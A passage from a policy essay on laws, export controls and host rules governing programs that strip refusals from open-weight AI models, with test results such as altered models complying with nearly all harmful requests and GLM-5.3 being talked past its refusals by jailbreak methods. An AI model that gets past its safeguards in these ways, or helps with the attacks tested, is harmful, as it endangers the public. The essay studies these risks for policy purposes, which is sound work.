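Even a strict licence is hard to enforce. A breach of contract claim works only against someone who accepted the terms, and a person who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may never have seen them. A copyright claim could reach that person, but only if copyright protects the weights. The developer would also have to find the people responsible, many of whom use false names, and show what it had lost. A removal program contains no model, so its author can publish it without anyone's licence, although testing it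 on Llama might breach Meta's terms.

### Export rules and published weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export control aimed at model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule excluded published weights, however powerful the model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this exclusion for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls.

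The exclusion followed the general treatment of published material, including most encryption source code. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying.

Even if the rule had survived, it would not have affected removal tools, because Heretic's source code is public, as are the altered models on Hugging Face. The government could add an exception for removal programs, as it did for printable gun files, but it would need a definition as precise as "ready for insertion" into a printer.

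Officials have also discussed sanctions on Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sanctions might discourage American companies from dealing with a Chinese laboratory, but they would do little about copies of its models already on people's computers.

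### The directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against a hosted model for the first time. Its Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the company's two most capable models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the bureau cited a possible jailbreak of the models' guardrails against cyberattacks.

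*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check every user's nationality at login, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

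The controls lasted eighteen days. The department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order damaged trust in American AI and encouraged foreign customers to choose open models. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it without worrying about borders. Z.ai may well have timed or worded its announcement in response, but it could not have trained the model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical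 staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born people are American citizens.

A single letter ordering one company to act was enough to take two models offline worldwide, but no order could have done the same to published weights. The order was also directed at the developer whose guardrails might have failed, rather than at whoever had found a way past them.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

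The directive was based on the assumption that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server could count as exporting the model. Lawyers disagree about this, and the government withdrew the directive without settling the question.

The argument against treating access to a hosted model as an export is that the model never leaves the United States. A user in Paris sends a question and receives text, while the weights stay in an American data centre. In advisory opinions on cloud computing dating back to 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated giving foreign customers the use of computing power as a service outside its rules. On that view, giving foreign customers access to a hosted model is also a service outside the rules.

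The argument in favour is stronger for particular answers than for access in general. Export law controls technical knowledge whatever its form, so a sufficiently detailed answer about a missile guidance system could need a licence, just as an engineer's email would. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four American developers. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that an expert thought arms export rules would probably control. The testers asked plain questions, without jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the tests show the legal problem is real, but not how useful the answers would be to a foreign army.

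The institute's researchers think the exporter in such a case is usually the company that developed and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. A company can also face civil liability for an export it didn't intend, even if the user tricked the model. The publication exclusion may not protect the company, because a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, and giving an answer to one customer doesn't make it public.

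The researchers limited this reasoning to closed models and set open-weight ones aside. But it fits a hosted service such as Abliteration.ai quite well, because the company chooses the model, alters it and decides who can use it. If a foreign customer received controlled missile data from the service, the company would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care, because it had removed the refusals itself. Export law may therefore already apply to some of an altered hosted model's output, although it does not prohibit altering the model.

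When a person runs a downloaded model at home, nobody sends them the answer, so there is no obvious exporter. The best candidate would be whoever published the weights, but the publication exclusion protects that publisher.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for proposed export controls, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), exporters would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, app or programming interface. The American directive, by contrast, had restricted that kind of use.

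The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The exemption would leave Chinese models that people have already altered outside the controls, and probably published removal methods too. The draft could have more effect on the future supply of altered models, many of which start from Chinese releases. If licensing made laboratories slower or less willing to publish, people would have fewer new models to alter. Whether that happens depends on how easy the simplified licence is to obtain.

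### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' working measure is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

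Llama 3.3 shows how high that is. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at about six times its number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The law firm Akerman describes a *Financial Times* test in which a journalist used Heretic to remove Llama 3.3's refusals in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. A computer performing 100 trillion operations a second, a generous figure for a laptop, would perform 6 × 10^16 operations in ten minutes. That is about one 35-millionth of the threshold, which the same computer would take more than 660 years to reach.

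Heretic's developer told the newspaper that people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models. If each had taken as much computing as this example, together they would have used a ten-thousandth of the amount that would make one person a provider of Llama 3.3.

If a modifier cannot find out how much computing the original model needed, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a fixed figure. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that figure is 10^23 operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, still more than 500,000 times the laptop's total. The threshold is a hundred times higher for a model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

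Computing power is a sensible measure of whether someone has made a model more capable, but a poor measure of removal, because removal mostly changes what a model refuses rather than what it is able to do. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could argue that removing the refusals from a very powerful model changes its systemic risk enough to matter. But a hobbyist could reply that the guidelines gave no warning of this, and the Commission would probably rather pursue a large company.

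Most modifiers would not have to restore the refusals even if they counted as providers. Their duties would cover only the modification, and would mainly involve documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious dangers. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, but they require very little of a person who alters a copy of Llama on a laptop.

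### Bans on tools made for abuse images

Britain has gone furthest in banning AI tools based on their purpose. Its Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025 and Parliament passed in 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. The definition of a tool includes programs and electronic data, so it can cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

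The British offence clearly covers an image model trained on abuse images, but it is much harder to apply to a general removal program because it depends on what a tool was made or adapted for. In the *Financial Times* test, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced child exploitation content, but the person who altered it may only have wanted a model that did not refuse. A prosecutor would need more evidence of purpose, such as an advertisement on an abuse forum, examples chosen to produce abuse images, or messages between the maker and users.

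Germany's constitutional court read the law on hacking tools similarly, also looking for visible evidence of a criminal aim. Britain's hacking-tool offence, Section 3A, may apply to some altered models too. A supplier who named a model for offensive hacking and promoted it to criminals would be at risk, but someone who wrote a general program for removing refusals would have a much better defence.

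The British government next promised, in December 2025, to ban nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the ban would go into the same bill. The ban was aimed at companies that supply tools designed for this use.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add nudification systems to the practices the AI Act prohibits. The text exempted systems with effective safety measures to stop users from making nudified images. In May, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a ban, which companies would have to comply with by 2 December 2026.

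Under the exception for safety measures in the Parliament's text, an image generator that refuses to undress people would be lawful, but an altered copy without that refusal might not be. Someone who removed the safeguard and offered the altered copy as a product in the EU could therefore break the law, even without advertising it for nudification. The ban would still not cover whoever wrote the removal program, because a program that contains no image model cannot make an image.

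### What no law covers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model, uses a program to remove its refusals and keeps the result private generally breaks no American, British or EU law, unless the altered model falls under one of the bans based on purpose. They may, however, breach a licence. If they later use the model to plan an attack or a fraud, ordinary criminal law applies, as it would if they had used a book.

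The person who published the removal program is usually in an even safer position. Akerman reports that GitHub allows source code that people might misuse, citing its "educational value" and its benefit to security work. GitHub could change that policy at any time, but that would be a business decision, since none of the laws above clearly requires it to remove a general-purpose program.

The legal gap is widest for text about weapons, drugs and cyberattacks. Bans on tools made for a particular purpose are easier to write for abuse images, because those images are illegal regardless of who makes them or why. But an explanation of how a nerve agent works can appear in a textbook, so a ban on tools "made for" dangerous text would have to separate lawful uses from harmful ones before anyone had asked the model a question.

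*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models. That seems right for removal tools, though part of the gap is deliberate. The drafters of the export rules meant to exempt published research, and the Commission set a high threshold so that thousands of small companies could adapt models without taking on a large developer's duties. To close the gap, as some bills pending in Congress try to do, legislators would have to cover removal tools without undoing those two choices.

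## How far does the comparison with AI models hold?

The comparison holds best for copying, since a removal program spreads as easily as DeCSS did and nobody can recall it. It is weakest for encryption, because restricting encryption made its users less secure, whereas a model's refusals mostly protect other people. Unlike the earlier technologies, an AI model is usually surpassed by a stronger one within months. In tests, altered models comply with nearly every harmful request, but the best-documented real-world harm comes from image generators that people modified to make sexual images.

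| Feature | Encryption software | DeCSS | Gun files | Removal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What else the user needs | A correspondent with compatible software | A disc and a DVD drive | A printer, some other parts and ammunition | Open weights and a computer that can run them |
| Whom the safeguard protects | The user | Film studios | The public | Mostly the public, sometimes the user |
| Lawful demand | Almost every online business | People who own discs | Hobbyists, where making guns at home is legal | Security teams, researchers and moderators, in unknown numbers |
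| Skill required | Little, once it was built into browsers | Little | Some, to print and assemble a working gun | Little for small models, much more for the largest |
| Does a copy go out of date? | Yes, when computers can break its keys | Not while people own DVDs | Hardly | It falls behind newer models but keeps its abilities |

### How long does it take to copy a model?

Removal programs are tiny, while the models they alter range from a few gigabytes to more than a thousand. The table below gives illustrative download times on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Each time in seconds is the size in bytes multiplied by eight, to convert it to bits, and divided by 100 million.

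| File | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Removal program | 60 kilobytes | 0.005 seconds |
| Small model that runs on a laptop | 5 gigabytes | About 7 minutes |
| Very large model | 700 gigabytes | About 16 hours |

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. If each weight takes up one byte, the model is close to the size of the largest file. At two bytes per weight, it would take about 33 hours to download.

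The studios' expert in the DeCSS case needed six hours to trade a single compressed film, so 16 hours is unlikely to discourage anyone who badly wants a powerful model.

Very large altered models are harder to give away. Sending a 700-gigabyte file to 1,000 people means moving 700 terabytes, which costs money and is hard to hide, so such files will tend to stay with a few large hosts. The distribution of compressed copies of altered models is already fairly concentrated. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* attributes 52% of them to three distributors.

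But the altered file doesn't have to be sent over the internet. Someone can legally download the original model from its developer and quickly apply a removal program on their own machine. A rule that removed every altered model from public websites would not prevent this unless it also covered the program or the original weights.

Many users don't need the largest models. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on making refusals harder to remove, cites an audit of more than 8,600 altered models, over half of them packaged for ordinary home computers. Model size therefore helps enforcement mainly against the most capable models, which also worry governments most.

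### What else does the user need?

A gun file needs a printer, ammunition and somebody who can assemble the parts, and police can look for each of these. DeCSS needed only a DVD, which the studios sold widely. A safeguard-removal tool needs a model with open weights. The studios could not stop selling DVDs without giving up that business, but an AI developer can keep its next model closed and still sell access to it.

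Hardware also limits who can run some models. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre equipment to run. A person without such equipment would have to rent it, and the rental company could ask questions. Someone with a small model on a laptop can run it without renting anything, so no rental company has a record of it or a chance to ask.

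An altered model can resemble either a gun file or DeCSS, depending on what its user asks for. Instructions for a weapon, like a gun file, are of little use without materials, equipment and some competence. Code that attacks a computer is closer to DeCSS, because it can start working as soon as somebody runs it.

### Why encryption is the odd case

Encryption is a safeguard, and the export rules withheld it from the people it would have protected. Someone who shopped online with a 40-bit browser was easier to rob than someone with a 128-bit one. But DeCSS, printable guns and removal tools get around a protection that exists for somebody else's benefit. Restricting removal tools would not make most people's bank accounts or messages less secure. Civil-liberties groups that use the encryption dispute as a precedent therefore need a further argument that restricting these tools would make people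 less safe.

In computer security, a model that refuses to write attack code can hinder people who are testing their own systems. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, argues that smaller security teams need advanced defensive tools. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay, makes a similar case and cites an accidental attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as an example of open models making defence easier. One incident is weak evidence for a general claim, and the essay defends open models as a whole, whether or not they have been altered.

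Even Anthropic, which has warned loudly about GLM-5.3, accepts that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems. Anthropic's own comparable model, Mythos, is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted may use it, Baptista and Chen report. So there is lawful demand for models that refuse less, and a company can meet some of it without giving the model to everybody. But vetting favours large, well-known organisations. A small security firm that Anthropic turns down, or never hears of, may have no equally good alternative to an altered open model.

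By 2000, practically everyone who bought something online needed strong encryption, whereas only specialists need an AI model that will write working attacks. Lawmakers could plausibly license access for those specialists, which they could not have done for every online shopper.

Open models have other benefits that are harder to count, such as decentralising power and enabling safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both, along with the risk that the models spread irreversibly and people use them without oversight. The benefits depend mostly on access to the weights, so a ban limited to removal tools would leave most of them intact, though researchers who study how refusals fail would lose the most.

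The lawful share of demand for altered models is unknown. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found, or about 410, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could include fraud tools whose makers hide their purpose, as well as ordinary chat and role-playing programs. The paper also counted applications rather than users, even though one popular program could account for more demand than hundreds of abandoned ones.

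### Do altered models go out of date?

People can still print a leaked gun design years later, and DeCSS still works on any disc that uses the old scrambling. An altered model keeps its abilities too, but its advantage over defenders shrinks as better models appear. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months in June 2026. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

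The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached much the same result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier.

A few months' delay can matter. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations in Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models appeared. Once a flaw is fixed, later attackers cannot use it, whatever model they have. American intelligence officials likewise wanted the encryption rules to provide delay rather than permanent control.

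A ban on removal tools would have trouble adding that much time. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so the head start came almost entirely from the months Z.ai took to build the model. To extend that head start, a ban would have to delay altered copies by months instead of days.

Some abilities lose little of their usefulness over time. A patch can make a particular attack useless, but people can still use the model to find new flaws. The chemistry of a poison doesn't change. If someone discovers a dangerous ability later, every copy that people have already downloaded will still have it.

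### What happened when researchers asked about terrorism

The broadest test so far is a pilot published in July 2026 by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorist use of the internet. It covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The researchers listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each test was a single written question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Some versions of a question stated a harmful purpose, some gave none, and some claimed to come from a researcher.

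The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. About a third of all answers gave help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Two of the 27 were altered models that anyone could download from well-known websites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If the questions were spread evenly, each figure is based on about 90 answers. That is enough to show that these two models had almost stopped refusing, but not enough to conclude much about altered models in general.

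The pilot also found that the original models often failed to refuse, particularly when users lied about their purpose, so a removal tool adds to help that users could already get. It probably makes the most difference where the original models refuse most reliably. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives, for example, but complied with about two-thirds of those about matters such as avoiding detection.

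Critics of such tests often say that the same information is available through a search engine, so the group ran equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how the models' answers differed. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate material that somebody could act on. This design is better than counting refusals, but the graders were judging text, and a convincing set of instructions can fail in the hands of someone who has never done the work.

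### The tests of GLM-5.3

In a September 2026 study, Anthropic tested what a model can do separately from what it will do when asked. To measure ability, it gave GLM-5.3 a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and asked the model to build a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that had prompted alarm that spring, succeeded in 56 (14%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks that involved taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.2 on none.

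To measure willingness, the researchers ran simulations in which they asked GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system. The model normally refuses such direct requests, so they tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each. With its safeguards removed, the model complied every time. The other two methods left the weights unchanged and still succeeded 64% and 92% of the time, so anyone willing to argue with the original model had a good chance of getting help without a removal tool.

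"Every time" applies only to that simulation. On a wider set of clearly harmful requests, the altered model still refused 2% to 12%, down from more than 90% before the change. All of these tests took place on isolated computers, and nobody attacked a real system.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it ends its study by asking governments to test the model's successors. Vonk notes that this request could be both sincere and convenient. Government tests broadly confirm Anthropic's findings but show a bigger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models. In September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, but about four months behind those models.

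Published scores for GLM-5.3 vary widely even on a single test. On ExploitBench, Anthropic reported 12%, Z.ai 54.4%, and CAISI 61.1%. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored each attempt separately, whereas CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts. A law that set a limit using such a score would have to specify the scoring method as well as the test.

Longer attacks remain difficult for the model. In tests by Irregular, an AI security company, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Completing an attack at least once doesn't show that the model can reliably succeed on the first try, but a criminal who can try hundreds of targets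 may not mind a low success rate.

### Does removing refusals make a model worse?

Removing a model's safeguards would be less dangerous if it also badly damaged the model. Anthropic found no drop in GLM-5.3's score on science questions after removing its safeguards, which suggests that a competent team can keep the damage small. But a science test would miss some kinds of damage, such as worse judgment in a long task, and other researchers have found that removal can change behaviour unrelated to refusals. A typical hobbyist also has less expertise than an Anthropic research team and might do more damage.

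This kind of damage also affects lawful users. A security team needs reliable results as much as a criminal does, and perhaps more, because it has to explain its findings to a client.

### From compliance to harm

Evidence that altered models have hurt people is much weaker than evidence that they comply with requests, at least for text. A model that complies may give a wrong answer, or the person who gets the answer may do nothing with it. Michigan Public describes the evidence of harm as anecdotal. Its examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, and somebody on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was told to try Heretic, the free removal program. The chat room member's claim is unverified, and the forum exchange shows only that criminals know the tool exists.

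The same goes for hackers on Russian-language forums. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that they were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. They were talking about jailbreaks, which don't require altering the model.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The list shows that violent people use AI, but it covers AI tools in general, and a link to a death does not mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

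On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious cyberattack to it, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Later that month, a wave of critical software flaws came to light, and Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He described the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, although he also thought some of the strain on security teams was a sign that the system was working.

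Lambert's first point was always limited, because investigators may take months to attribute an attack and can seldom tell which model the attacker used. His second point concerns AI in general, because a rise in reported flaws could come from defenders using closed models as well as attackers using open ones, and neither group has to be using an altered model.

Harm is much better documented for images. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of sexual images and videos made without the subject's consent, likewise attributes more of the harm to adapted versions of open models than to the original releases.

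Those cases support action against some altered models, but they are an imperfect guide to general removal tools. People who adapt an image generator this way usually train it on more pictures, which adds a new ability as well as removing a restriction. The original model's training data also seems to matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 37,075 models tagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work that were based on the first generation of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. Only 186 were based on the second generation, for which the developer had filtered sexual images out of the training data. People adapted the second generation much less overall, so filtering cannot explain the whole difference. The study also found similar abuse involving videos from Grok Imagine, a closed model with weak controls.

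Some of the harm from text models may come from encouragement rather than information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, the research centre that gave the House demonstration, told Michigan Public that some altered models respond to a plan for a bombing with cheerful enthusiasm. He worries about the effect on people who have no other company. Comparing these models to a search engine leaves this out, because a search engine does not praise the person using it. But the effect on isolated people is still a hypothesis, and tests so far have measured single answers rather than weeks of conversation.

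### Would determined users manage without ready-made tools?

Defenders of removal tools often argue that serious criminals would manage without them. The GLM-5.3 study gives this argument some support. Removing the model's safeguards took about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, and might not need to remove the safeguards at all, since the unaltered model often complied with harmful requests.

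The argument is weaker for people with less money, skill or patience. Ready-made tools matter most to them, just as default settings determined whether ordinary people used encryption in the 1990s. Whether the tools matter for public safety depends on what these people could do with an altered model.

Scholars who doubt that AI will transform terrorism point out that terrorists usually choose tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. They conclude that AI will mostly make existing methods more efficient and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical. The head of Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an altered model on a private computer is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can see what the user asks or cut off access. He is right that such a model fits the description, but that does not mean many terrorists will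 adopt it. Even ordinary businesses have been slow to reorganize their work around AI.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much skill the model can supply. In one session of the GLM-5.3 study, a researcher left the model to work on a popular browser for a day. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher spent less than an hour on the task, but was a specialist who knew what to ask for and could recognise a working result. Nobody has published a comparable trial with beginners, which would test more directly whether ready-made altered models let people carry out serious attacks they otherwise could not.

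## Whom should a rule bind: toolmakers, hosts or model developers?

A rule is most likely to work if it binds companies that rent out altered models and developers who have not yet published their weights. Both have a business to lose and can still change what they do. A ban on safeguard-removal tools would mainly burden programmers who publish under their own names, while existing copies would stay in use. Large hosts can delete files quickly, but uploaders often repost them on another site.

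Legislators have six main options, and could combine several of them.

| Option | Target | Likely effect | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on distributing tools | Programmers and uploaders | Small, because copies remain | Deters research and open publication | Section 1201 and DeCSS |
| Limits on paid services and advertising | Companies such as Abliteration.ai | Closes or monitors the easiest route for unskilled users | Identity checks and less privacy | 321 Studios |
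| Duties on hosts | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites | Makes altered models harder to find | Wrongful removals | Nintendo's notices to GitHub |
| Duties on developers before release | Companies that publish weights | Potentially large for future models, none for existing ones | Fewer or less capable open models | Laws on printers that refuse to print guns |
| Heavier penalties for harmful use | People who commit crimes with a model | Mostly punishment after the harm | Low for lawful users | Hacking laws based on intent |
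| Notification and a research safe harbour | Toolmakers and researchers | Better information, no scarcity | Some paperwork | The email rule for encryption code |

### Banning the programs

A general ban would make it illegal to publish a program such as Heretic or a model altered with it. Courts could identify Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, but would have more trouble identifying the many uploaders who use pseudonyms.

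A ban on removal programs might still achieve a little more than the ban on DeCSS did. A removal program probably needs some maintenance as developers release models with new designs, whereas DeCSS needed no updates because the scrambling on DVDs never changed. If a ban drove away the maintainers, altered versions of new models might take longer to appear. But anonymous programmers could take over, as they did after Nintendo shut down Yuzu.

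Weidmann's best argument against banning removal tools is that a ban would worsen an imbalance of power. AI companies and the organisations they vet can use models with fewer restrictions than the public gets. A ban would leave that access in place and take away the closest substitute everyone else has.

Weidmann's objection is serious where a model refuses to discuss politics, sex or medicine, because a cautious company then decides what adults can read. It has less force for nerve agents, because giving everybody the same help with them would not weaken the powerful, and some of the new users would want to hurt people. A ban limited to a few named dangers would address much of the objection, but it would be awkward to apply, since removal programs generally weaken all of a model's refusals together.

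### Limiting paid services and advertising

Abliteration.ai charges $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). A law could require the company to verify and record its customers' identities and cut off anyone it learns is planning a crime.

Those duties would let security teams keep their access, but the records would create risks. A company testing a bank's defences doesn't want a third party to store its questions. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring the service to record who its customers are and when they used it, but not what they asked.

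Payment companies can also put pressure on a business. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people under pressure from the payment processors it depended on. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, so the models remained available.

A hosted service is harder to move than a file. Its customers have no copy to upload elsewhere, and a competitor replacing it with an equally large model would have to pay for data-centre equipment. The competitor could operate from a country with no such rules, but foreign companies also need a way to take payments. A rule on paid services would probably reduce casual use of the largest altered models, but it would not affect small ones that run on a laptop.

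Restrictions on advertising are easier both to obey and to avoid. A law could forbid companies to advertise a model as a tool for breaking into computers without permission. Honest security firms could comply by describing their authorised work, but criminals' suppliers could also comply by giving their product a bland name. The restriction would still have some value, because beginners find these products through their descriptions, and a supplier who ignored it would give prosecutors evidence of intent.

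### What hosts already do

Hugging Face already has a purpose test. Stokel-Walker reports that its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy does not settle whether a model that does not refuse requests is "designed" for any of those things.

In October 2026, Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version advertised for offensive cyber operations, but more than a month later the site still had other models with similar descriptions. One page described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed that in their tests it had produced ransomware and working keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. That model appears to violate the policy's wording at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it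 had removed one and not the others.

Its record on sexual deepfakes is similar. The policy forbids sexual content created without the subject's consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of these tools after press investigations. Many others remained when Transformer looked again for *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, and most of the uploaders it had identified apparently still had accounts. The company seems to act mainly after public complaints, though outsiders cannot count unreported removals.

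Hosts can be thorough when a file endangers the person who downloads it. In November 2026 the company Malspark reported five harmful model repositories on Hugging Face, most with "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were meant to trick AI agents into downloading and running a script. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November.

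Ollama, another service that distributes models, still offered one of the files that day, and the file's page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised it by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so hosts could share a list of prohibited files' hashes and easily find exact copies. But changing a single byte changes the hash, and people often compress altered models in several ways, each producing a different file. Hash lists would therefore catch careless reposting more than deliberate evasion.

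GitHub accepts code with educational or security value, so it could allow a removal program even if some models made with the program broke Hugging Face's stricter rules.

### What a host could reasonably have to do

A host can read a model's description and delete the file, but it cannot see what someone does after downloading it, so its duties should be limited accordingly. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal obligations should match what each party knows and controls, and objects to laws that expect open-source developers to monitor everyone who uses their work.

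Slater's main example is a California law on children's ages, which required operating system makers to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. This suited Apple and Microsoft, but many versions of Linux come from volunteers who do not run user accounts. After open-source groups complained, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system or app under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it. The same exemption in a law on removal tools would exempt Heretic entirely, so legislators would need to adopt Slater's reasoning without copying the exemption's wording.

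For a host, the reasoning supports a duty to answer specific complaints by a deadline, explain its decisions and treat copies of the same model alike, but not a duty to prevent every harmful upload. Judge Kaplan used similar reasoning in the DeCSS case when he limited liability for links.

The workload would be manageable. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 12,360 repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* would take 3,090 hours, or less than two years' work for one person. Testing what each model can do would take far longer, and new uploads would keep arriving, so a host would probably review descriptions first and test only the most capable models.

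Hugging Face can also restrict access to a model instead of hosting it openly or deleting it. The maker of the model it removed still offers another altered version of GLM-5.3 there, and users must accept conditions before downloading the files. Accepting them may currently take little more than a click. A host could instead require users to verify their identity before downloading the most dangerous models, which would help researchers keep access and give investigators somewhere to start.

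### What developers can do before release

A duty on developers has to apply before they publish the weights. California legislators tried to impose such a duty in 2024 with a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to protect those models against "unsafe post-training modifications", according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

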